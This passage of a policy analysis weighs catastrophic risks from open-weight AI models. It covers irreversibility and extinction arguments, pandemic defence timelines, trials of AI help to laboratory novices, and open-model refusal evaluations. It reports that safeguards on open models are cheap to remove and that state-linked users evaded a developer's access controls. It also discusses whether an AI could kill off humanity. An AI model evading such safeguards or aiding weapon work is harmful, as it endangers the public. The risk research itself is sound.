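AI might instead let someone who could once have built only a bomb make a weapon that spreads. The old record would then describe attackers who lacked the ability that now matters. If that ability became widely available a year ago, only one of the 25 empty years is relevant. The exact upper bound on the annual probability from one empty year is 95%, which excludes very little.

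Sceptics can reply that people have predicted breaks with the past before, yet the power law for terrorism held through the fall of communism, the spread of suicide attacks and the disappearance of many terrorist groups. Some of the old record should also remain useful, since publishing a model probably does not change how many people want to kill indiscriminately. These are good reasons to demand a specific account of what AI changes, but forty years of stability among conventional attacks is weak evidence about contagious ones. The old record may instead overstate the present danger if defences have improved, because it reflects the defences of its time.

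### What small incidents can reveal

Small incidents are better evidence about the parts of an attack than about its final death toll. Counting attempts helps to estimate n in the formula for at least one success. It also helps to bound p, since if 30 comparable attempts have all failed, the rule of three puts the chance of success per attempt below about 10%. But investigators may never hear of attempts abandoned early, and governments may keep the ones they stop secret. Attempts made with older tools may also be weak evidence about those made with newer ones.

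Near misses show which barriers failed. A group that completed eight steps of a ten-step attack is more worrying than one that police arrested at the first step, though both appear as failed attacks in an incident count. Near misses are hard to interpret, because the same arrest can be evidence that the last barrier works or that defenders were lucky.

Incidents also show how fast defenders recover. Security teams can measure how long a software company takes to issue a patch and how many customers install it. Long delays after small attacks suggest that defenders would also struggle with larger ones, but fast recovery is weaker evidence that they would cope. For example, a hospital's ability to restore its files from backups in two days doesn't show how quickly a country could produce a vaccine.

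In a method called precursor analysis, nuclear safety engineers study incidents that went part of the way towards an accident and estimate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed. Suppose an attack has to pass five barriers, and investigators find one attempt a year that passes three. If each of the last two barriers fails independently 10% of the time, the yearly chance of a completed attack is about 1%, even though nobody has ever completed one. If the two barriers always fail together, the chance is 10%. The method needs a list of possible routes to disaster, so it misses any route that nobody has thought of. It also needs failure rates for the final barriers, which incidents reach least often.

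Experts often have to estimate those rates, and quantitative AI risk models depend heavily on such judgments. In a structured exercise, experts give their estimates separately, explain them and revise them after seeing the others' reasons. Organisers may also ask questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who answer them well. These steps reduce the influence of the most confident expert, but they cannot remove an assumption that all the experts share.

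How the organisers combine the experts' answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. If five experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 1.2%, most of which comes from the expert who answered 5%. For an attack that kills 10 million people, the median gives 10,000 expected deaths a year and the mean gives about 122,000.

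It would also take a long time to learn from experience which expert was right. If one expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.2% a year and another at 2%, the chance of ten years without one is 98% on the first estimate and 82% on the second. Ten such years would be only slight evidence for the first estimate, and by then the developer would long since have published the weights.

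## How irreversible are different kinds of catastrophe?

To compare catastrophes, an analyst needs to know, besides the death toll, what the survivors can restore, how long it takes them, and whether the harm keeps spreading after the attacker stops. The death toll alone doesn't measure recovery. An attack that stops every train in a country for a week may kill nobody, while an epidemic may kill millions in a society that is richer ten years later than it was before.

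### When is a loss irreversible?

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that every choice is irreversible in some respect, because time runs in one direction. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working cannot get that afternoon back. A permanent loss can also be trivial, like the loss of a wisdom tooth.

Sunstein suggests asking what restoration would cost, which makes irreversibility a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. People can often restore a damaged forest at some expense, but no payment can bring back 200 people killed by air pollution. On this reading, irreversibility is one part of how serious a harm is, so it makes a large harm worse but does not make a small one an emergency.

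He also describes two narrower meanings. Economists use the word for commitments that nobody can recover, which is why keeping options open can be worth paying for. In environmental ethics, the word often means that a loss is unique. People who mourn an extinct species do not think money could make up for it. This second meaning affects how people think about a loss but does not establish how much to spend on preventing it.

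Every option in a decision may lead to irreversible losses. In Sunstein's example, cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own. Similarly, withholding an open model could delay a medicine that would have saved lives.

Irreversible harm need not be catastrophic, and *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes separate precautionary principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms. Under the first, regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm later if it is poorly understood. Under the second, they should take special precautions against the worst case if it is catastrophic. Both principles would apply to a deliberate pandemic.

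### A scale of six steps

Sunstein's continuum has no natural divisions, but six steps cover the catastrophes that matter for open models.

| Step | What people can restore | How long it takes | Does the harm spread after the attacker stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interrupted service | Almost everything | Hours to days | Rarely, unless a program copies itself |
| 2. Destroyed physical systems | Buildings and equipment | Months to years | Only to services that depend on them |
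| 3. Mass death, after which society recovers | The economy and institutions, but not the dead | Years to decades | Yes, if the cause is contagious |
| 4. A permanently established pathogen | Most of normal life, with continuing illness | Decades to remove the pathogen, if anyone can | Yes, indefinitely |
| 5. Social collapse | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps generations | Yes, through hunger, disease and conflict |
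| 6. Extinction | Nothing | Never | Until nobody is left |

The steps rank harms by how much people can restore, not by size. A new strain of the common cold would belong to step 4, while a nuclear bomb that killed a million people would belong to step 3. One event can also cause harms at several steps.

Step 1 has many cases. Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel used on the American east coast, shut its pipeline after a ransomware attack in May 2021 and restarted it within a week. The clearest cases of step 2 come from wars and natural disasters. Engineers took about two years to repair the port of Kobe after the 1995 earthquake, and some of its shipping traffic never returned, so even a complete repair may not restore everything.

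The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed about 1% to 5% of the people then alive, belongs to step 3. Yet the pandemic and both world wars are barely visible on a graph of world population in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The population kept growing, although the deaths were irreversible.

The 1918 virus also reached step 4, because its descendants still circulate as seasonal influenza. No known attack on people has permanently established a new disease, but in 1952 a retired French physician established one among Europe's rabbits when he released the myxoma virus to get rid of those on his estate. Within about two years it had killed most of the wild rabbits in France and spread to neighbouring countries, and it is still present in Europe. Diseases that reach this step can sometimes still be eradicated, as smallpox was by 1980 through vaccination campaigns,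 after infecting people for many centuries.

Step 5 has regional cases but no global one. Researchers estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, and whole societies fell apart amid conquest and disease. Roman's *Theories and Models* starts from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. A city that loses its government and trade could meet that definition even if most of its people survived.

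There is no historical case of human extinction, and nobody would be left to record one. Disease contributed to about 4% of the known extinctions of other species since 1500, but those species had no medical care or travel restrictions to limit its spread.

### What a simulation of collapse can tell us

Researchers have built models because there is no global case to study. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In each, a civilisation uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, then lies dormant for a set number of years before part of the original stock returns and growth resumes.

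One of the ten futures is an authoritarian society that starts with 400 units of resources and uses 1.2 a year. Without a random disaster, it lasts 333 years. After the collapse it is dormant for 40 years and gets back 15% of the original stock, or 60 units, which last another 50 years. From then on it alternates between 50 active years and 40 dormant ones. If 30% of the stock returned, each later active period would last 100 years. A society can therefore recover from a collapse and still be much more fragile than before.

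Across the ten futures, civilisation was active for between 38% and 100% of the time. The results were most sensitive to how fast a society used its resources and how much of the stock came back. But Blanco and colleagues chose the recovery figures to fit their stories about each future, and they say the figures are not based on observation. Society also always recovers within about a century in the simulation, so the results can only show what might follow a recovery, not whether one would happen.

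### Where Bostrom and Ord draw the line

The best-known way of drawing these distinctions is the grid in Bostrom's paper, which has two axes, scope and severity. Scope is the number of people at risk, and it runs from personal through local, global and trans-generational to pan-generational, which means almost all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. A car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and crushing, and a genocide is crushing for a particular group. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. Bostrom treats probability as a third dimension.

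Bostrom's grid has no separate axis for reversibility. A fatal car crash is as irreversible for its victim as any larger disaster, but it sits near the bottom of the scope axis because it affects one person. Permanence affects a disaster's place in the grid mainly when the harm reaches later generations. The grid suits Bostrom's purpose of deciding what humanity should work on first, but it is less useful for planning repairs after an attack.

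The scheme also has moral critics. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's earlier version set the bar for existential risk needlessly high and put planetary-scale historical violence in a lesser category. Bostrom could answer that existential risk is about the future and does not measure how much victims suffered. The objection still matters if governments treat only existential risks as worth preventing, because that would exclude every attack at step 3.

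The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists three forms: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. The definition names humanity, but Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* explains that Ord does not mean that only humans count.

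Both writers therefore draw their main dividing line through the middle of step 5, between a collapse that people recover from after 300 years and one that lasts forever. Survivors would have no way of knowing which one they were in. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether a definition should depend on how events turn out or on the prospects when the catastrophe happens. If a collapsed society has an even chance of recovering, then judged by its prospects it has already lost about half the expected value of its future. If the definition depends on how events turn out, nobody can classify the collapse until recovery happens or becomes impossible.

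### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for treating extinction as different in kind. In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

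Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Counting deaths alone gives the opposite answer. In a world of eight billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion, and the second kills only 80 million more. Parfit's reason was that the survivors of the first war could rebuild. The Earth should remain habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the second war would prevent nearly all of the history that humanity could have had.

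Bostrom estimates that extinction would prevent at least 10^16 future lives of normal length, if Earth could otherwise support a billion people at a time for a billion years. That is more than a million lives for each person now alive. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

The same arithmetic makes even a small chance of permanent collapse very important. If the first war left a 0.1% chance that civilisation never recovered, the expected loss would be about 10^13 future lives, over a thousand times the number of people the war killed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly separates temporary from permanent harm in its economic model of dangerous biology. Most biological disasters in the model reduce welfare only in the years when they occur. Disasters that permanently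 stop progress, including ones that leave some people alive in a ruined society, have a smaller yearly probability.

This reasoning depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Bostrom acknowledges this, and assumes that a life has the same value whether the person already exists or might be born later. Many philosophers reject that assumption. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and a person who is never conceived loses nothing. Jan Narveson summarised the idea in 1973 by saying that he favoured making people happy but was neutral about making happy people.

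On that view, the war that kills everyone is still the worst outcome, but it is worse than the other war mainly because 80 million more people die, along with whatever the living lose when their plans for their children fail. The difference between collapse and extinction is then one of degree, and it is far smaller than the difference between peace and a war that kills billions.

Parfit also raised a well-known problem for person-affecting views. Large policies change who meets whom, and so which children are born. If a policy ruins the world for people living 200 years later, those people might never have existed without it, so it seems to have harmed none of them. Most people still think the policy is wrong, which suggests that future people matter to some extent, but not necessarily that 10^16 possible lives outweigh everything else.

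Some reasons to treat extinction as special don't depend on adding up future lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the human future as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Extinction would end that project, while a collapse might only interrupt it.

Readers can assess the dispute about open models without deciding how much future lives count, because a pandemic that killed 10 million people would be a grave wrong on either view. The question matters more when someone weighs a tiny chance of extinction against large and certain benefits to people alive today, since the result may then depend almost entirely on the answer.

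### Would a collapse lead to extinction?

Parfit's comparison also assumes that the 1% would survive. Luisa Rodriguez has published the most detailed examination of that assumption, asking whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. She defines a collapse as almost all of the world's critical systems, including industrial food, water, power and government, producing little or nothing for more than six months.

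She worked through three cases, using a world population of about eight billion:

- Half of all people die, but roads, power lines and the climate are unharmed. She calls extinction exceedingly unlikely.
- Ninety per cent die, and the survivors face major damage and a nuclear winter. Extinction is very unlikely.
- All but 0.01% die, which leaves 800,000 people with extensive damage and a temporary change in the climate. Extinction is fairly unlikely, and she is much less sure of this.

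Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000. This threshold is far above the 100 to 1,000 people she thinks a population needs for genetic reasons, because survivors would be scattered and would face droughts, storms and failed harvests.

Rodriguez expects stored food and fuel to give some survivors between a year and a decade to learn how to farm and fish. She also assumes that groups of survivors would live or die independently of one another. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. If they live in eight groups of a million instead, with the same odds for each group, the chance that every group dies out is 92%. Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that a group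 of a million would be that likely to die out.

This is again the formula for at least one success, with groups of survivors in place of attackers, and it also assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A disease that reached every group could kill them all, however many there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation between the groups' fates would make her figures too low.

Some historical evidence supports the pessimists. She describes the Franklin expedition, whose hundred or more well-supplied explorers died in the Arctic while the local Inuit lived there by hunting. Most people in rich countries would be as helpless without supermarkets. But between one and two billion people probably live by subsistence farming, and she expects at least a tenth of them to keep the skills and means to go on.

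Her conclusion leaves out slower routes to extinction, such as a second catastrophe striking a weakened population, or centuries of stagnation. It also does not settle whether the survivors would rebuild an industrial society. Pessimists point out that earlier generations have already mined the most accessible coal and ore. Optimists reply that the ruins would contain plenty of refined metal and that some books would survive.

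Bostrom expects that civilisation would eventually be rebuilt even after a complete collapse, and says that anyone who predicts a permanent one needs to explain why recovery would fail. He also doubts that civilisation would collapse and recover endlessly, because the cause would have to be strong enough to destroy it each time, too weak to kill everyone, and unaffected by anything survivors had learned. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who predicts extinction must likewise show why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail across the many places and conditions in which people live. They add that evidence for one stage does not establish the next.

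### How far could each kind of attack reach?

An attack on infrastructure starts at step 1 or 2, because it breaks things people know how to rebuild. It reaches step 3 if people die for lack of water, heat or medicine before the repairs are finished. It would reach step 5 only if nearly every critical system failed, in nearly every country, for longer than stocks last. Most of the experts Rodriguez consulted thought that very unlikely even if half the world's population died, provided the infrastructure was undamaged.

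If critical systems collapsed and did not return, Rodriguez expects that only several tens of millions of people, out of billions, would survive indefinitely. The danger from an attack on infrastructure therefore depends mostly on whether repairs happen faster than supplies run out. The attack usually does not grow, although a program that copies itself can spread to new systems, and outages can cascade from power to water and hospitals.

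A contagious disease can start at step 3 and reach step 4 with no further effort from the attacker, as the history of influenza shows. Step 5 is harder to judge. One expert told Rodriguez that some specialists think the economy would collapse if 40% of people died or stopped working, but she could not find a written source for the claim. She was more optimistic, because four billion survivors would probably keep essential systems running in some regions. No modern pandemic has come close to killing 40% of the world's population.

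The RAND scientist Michael Vermeer and two colleagues studied whether an AI that set out to kill everyone could succeed, which is a harder test than whether a person with an open model could. Vermeer reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they concluded nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if every warhead were launched. They considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

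The main obstacle the RAND team found was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to keep finding and killing them after society had begun to collapse. A human group would have to do this while relying on the same failing supplies as everyone else. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the team studied only nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and that a future AI need not limit itself to those. This is a fair criticism of any general claim that AI could not cause extinction, but the reply does not describe how a person using an open model could do so.

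## Can defence against a deliberate pandemic keep pace with the attack?

After an attacker releases a contagious pathogen, defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify its cause, and design, test, manufacture and deliver a remedy, all while infections multiply. Gopal and colleagues raised this worry early, in a 2023 paper on whether publishing the weights of future language models would widen access to pandemic pathogens. The response to Covid-19 shows how long each stage can take, even though it produced vaccines faster than any earlier programme.

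### What each delay costs

Ten doublings multiply infections about a thousandfold, so the harm from each delay depends on how many doublings occur during it. Early estimates of Covid-19's doubling time, before most people took precautions, ranged from under three days to about a week. The table uses five days for unchecked spread and 20 days for spread that precautions have slowed.

| Stage | Covid-19 dates | Days | Doublings at 5 days each | Doublings at 20 days each |
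|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known illness to public report | About 10 December to 31 December 2019 | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Report to published genome | 31 December to 11 January 2020 | 11 | 2 | Under 1 |
| Genome to first trial volunteer | 11 January to 16 March | 65 | 13 | 3 |
| First volunteer to start of large trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | 27 | 7 |
| Large trials to British authorisation | 27 July to 2 December | 128 | 26 | 6 |
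| Authorisation to one dose for half the world | 2 December to early November 2021 | About 335 | 67 | 17 |

Infections from a real disease could not double that many times. Starting from one infection, 33 doublings would exceed the world's population of about eight billion and, at five days each, take 165 days. A disease spreading at that pace would have run out of people to infect months before Britain authorised a vaccine, 326 days after Chinese scientists published the genome.

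Covid-19 spread more slowly than that, largely because people stayed at home and governments restricted travel and gatherings. Even so, countries had recorded about 1.5 million deaths by the time Britain authorised a vaccine. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines still prevented between 14 million and 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

Amodei's warning that defence would take years is too pessimistic about vaccine authorisation, which took less than a year for Covid-19. It is about right for delivery, since it took 22 months after the virus's genome was published for half the world's people to receive a dose. By then, fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries had received one.

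In 2021 the British government, which then chaired the G7, launched the 100 Days Mission to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of the recognition of a pandemic threat. If that target had been met for Covid-19, counting from the publication of the genome, a vaccine would have been ready on 20 April 2020, when the recorded death toll was still below 200,000. But in 100 days, 1,000 infections would grow to about a billion if they doubled every five days, and to 32,000 if they doubled every 20 days. Delivery would add months, because the target covers only the time until a vaccine is ready for first use.

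Defenders can contain an outbreak before they have a vaccine, because it shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. New Zealand closed its border and imposed a lockdown in March 2020, and it recorded fewer than 60 Covid-19 deaths before 2022, by which time most adults had received a vaccine. But New Zealand is an island country that had about two months' warning from outbreaks elsewhere, and the place where an attack begins would get no such warning.

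### Which delays could AI shorten?

Faster vaccine design would have saved very little time in 2020. Moderna and American government scientists settled on the genetic sequence for their vaccine on 13 January, two days after the genome appeared. Trials and regulatory review took up 261 of the 326 days before the British authorisation. Even if AI had removed every delay before the first injection, those 261 days would have allowed 52 doublings at the faster rate and 13 at the slower one.

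The two-day design depended on years of earlier research into related viruses, so AI might save much more time against an unfamiliar pathogen. It might also help doctors notice an unusual outbreak sooner. But a trial of whether a vaccine prevents disease has to wait until enough volunteers fall ill, and better software can't speed that up. Pfizer and BioNTech's main result came from 170 cases of Covid-19 among about 43,000 volunteers. Manufacturers can save time by making doses before the trial results arrive, as the American government paid them to do, but that takes money and factories.

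Laboratory work is a bottleneck for both sides. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Delay harms the defender more, because an attacker can spend an extra year preparing in secret, whereas any delay after the release gives the disease more time to spread.

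If AI halves the time that each side needs, an attacker is ready in one year instead of two, and defenders authorise a vaccine in 163 days instead of 326. If infections double every five days, 163 days is still almost long enough for one infection to spread to the whole world. If they double every 20 days, the faster vaccine cuts the growth in infections before authorisation from about 80,000-fold to under 300-fold. Equal gains in speed can therefore leave defenders nearly helpless or much safer, depending on whether they can slow the spread until a vaccine is authorised.

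### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

A deliberate pandemic requires somebody to make and release a suitable pathogen. The best evidence on whether AI helps with the laboratory work is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

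Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner on average. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

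Participants found the models less useful as the weeks went by, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times for its article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced answers "that looked plausible but were wrong".

### What can so small a trial exclude?

Nine successes are too few for a precise comparison. For the core sequence, the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting novices' chance of success to about a quarter of what it was, or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rate they observed without AI, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and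 a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models had a very large average effect under these conditions, such as a fivefold rise in novices' success. It also gives little support to simply multiplying the benefits across steps. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The researchers' model estimated only 1.3 times for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, perhaps partly because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others.

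An average across ordinary volunteers also describes the typical case, and it can miss a large effect on a few people. Suppose AI turned one novice in 1,000 into a competent virologist and did nothing for the rest. A group of 77 would have a 93% chance of including no such person, and the trial would then find no effect. A million users would include about 1,000 such people, though very few of them would want to hurt anyone.

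The result may also go out of date quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It focuses on a choice that participants made at a computer before one of the laboratory tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to use a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The hands-on success rate was therefore as high as 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied.

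Those 29 may have been more able than the others, so better advice might not have given everyone a 41% chance. Still, the reanalysis weakens the case that the failures were entirely due to a lack of manual skill. It also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. As of October 2026, nobody had published a comparable randomised trial of these models.

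Results from written tests have long been more alarming. On a set of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times. Recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, so the novices seem to have used only about half of the models' ability. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting.

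*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) went further and argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The trial counts against that claim for a typical novice with eight weeks in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about someone who is willing to spend years on the project or already has scientific training.

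### What do we know about open models?

The models in the trial were closed, but leading open models have probably overtaken them since. The 2026 RAND tests that found safeguards cheap to remove also found the models comparable in capability to frontier models, which makes losing the safeguards matter more. Guerra describes such evaluations as snapshots because the risk of an attack is so hard to test from beginning to end.

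The most detailed public results concern GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its cyber test.

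*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is somewhat less alarming. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it measures how readily the model answers rather than how useful the answers are.

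The two evaluations may differ because they framed their requests differently. In cybersecurity, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused practical tasks that involved writing attack code. CAISI tested the model with its safeguards in place, so its refusal rates do not apply to a user who has removed them. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so a release could weaken the safeguards on those models too.

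GLM-5.2 is not unusual among open models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 open and closed models from ten developers. The share of dangerous biology questions that each model refused ranged from under 10% to almost all, and no open-weight model came close to the highest rate. Developers often know little about what their open models could do once users modify them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

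Closed-model developers publish their own judgements about biological risk. In a system card from September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model had reached CB-1, its threshold for significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, but not CB-2, which concerns new kinds of weapon with the potential for even greater harm. Anthropic based these judgements about what the model might enable on tests and expert opinion. Reaching CB-1 does not mean that anyone has built a weapon with the model's help.

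Such judgements about closed models can give early warning about open ones. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. CAISI found the open model GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. If that is also true in biology, anyone could download a model of roughly that ability six months after OpenAI's warning. But CAISI compared the models on mathematics, software, cybersecurity and general science, so its results do not establish that they are equally dangerous in biology.

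### From information to a working attack

Even if a model answers every question correctly, an attacker still has most of the work to do. According to Guerra, the attacker would have to obtain materials, make and test the pathogen, turn it into a weapon and release it. Hong and colleagues gave the participants in their trial an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and simplified some tasks. Participants also didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project or avoid attracting attention. The 5% to 7% who completed the core sequence were therefore much further from a working attack than the figure may suggest.

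The tests could also understate the danger, since most focus on making a pathogen in a laboratory. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that specialists understand the operational side of an attack less well. AI systems already handle planning and logistics well in some other fields, so they may help with parts of an attack that laboratory trials do not cover.

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about people with scientific training than about novices. The largest trial therefore tested the group that worried them less, novices. In tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally helped experts work faster but often confused beginners. Experts also start with better odds at each step, and a modest improvement adds most to the chance of completing a long chain of steps when those odds are already high.

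AI agents may narrow the gap between the two groups by operating specialised biological design tools, which can predict the structure of proteins or the effects of genetic changes but are hard for an untrained person to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents and found that they could carry out initial interactions with such tools. This could lower the expertise a user needs, but operating a tool is much easier than designing something that works, and the researchers recommended testing design ability separately.

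Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. That is too few to show whether the main barrier has been a lack of knowledge, materials or motive, though Batalis suspects that most people with the skills have no wish to attack. AI could add a great deal to the danger if the main barrier was knowledge, but better models would add much less if it was motive.

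In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of possible biological misuse on its service since the previous December. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two involved research to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. It concluded that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" were routinely evading its access controls, and acknowledged that their intentions were hard to determine. Developers of open models have no such records of use, so a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that nobody is attempting the same work with those models.

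Defenders can try to interrupt an attack before a pathogen is released. RAND (2026) proposed nine measures, from screening people who buy biological materials to early warning and a rapid response to outbreaks. RAND argues that restrictions may stop a lone individual, but that a well-funded group or a state is more likely to give up if it expects to be caught. Some measures will take years to build, and several lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

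The comparison between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 suggests that open models follow closed ones by about six months. If that lag continues, defenders who are warned about a closed model will have about six months to prepare before anyone can download an equivalent. That is shorter than the 261 days from the first volunteer's injection to Britain's authorisation of a Covid-19 vaccine, and far shorter than the years that some of RAND's measures would need.

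## Can an attack on infrastructure do harm that cannot be repaired?

Attacks on computer networks are common, and most victims recover. Researchers at the security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*. Some attackers used AI, but the team found no case in which AI ran the whole attack.

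Average parity is a sensible way to judge incidents like these. Patches close the flaws, and a company with sound backups can wipe its machines and restore its files. Security teams publish what they learn, which helps others defend against similar attacks. Stolen data is an exception, because nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again, but a leak rarely threatens a whole society.

AI can speed up these repairs. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, in which AI found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. The gap matters because a defender has to fix a flaw after finding it, while an attacker only has to find it.

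### Four attacks and how the victims recovered

The best-known attacks on infrastructure caused serious disruption, but the victims restored most services within hours or weeks.

| Attack | What stopped | Time to restore | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | Power to about 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | No reliable total |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2016 | Power to part of Kyiv | Just over an hour | No reliable total |
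| NotPetya, June 2017 | Computers at companies in dozens of countries | Days to months | Over $10 billion, by a White House estimate |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A pipeline carrying about 45% of the fuel used on the American east coast | Five days to restart | A $4.4 million ransom, about half of it later recovered, plus lost business |

In 2015 attackers cut the power remotely and damaged the software that three Ukrainian electricity companies used to control their substations. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, but the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months while they repaired their systems.

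The 2016 attack caused a shorter outage but may have been more ambitious. Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment, so that restoring the power might damage machinery. That part of the attack failed. In a count of incidents, the attack would appear as an outage of about an hour, but engineers who study precursors would treat it as a near miss.

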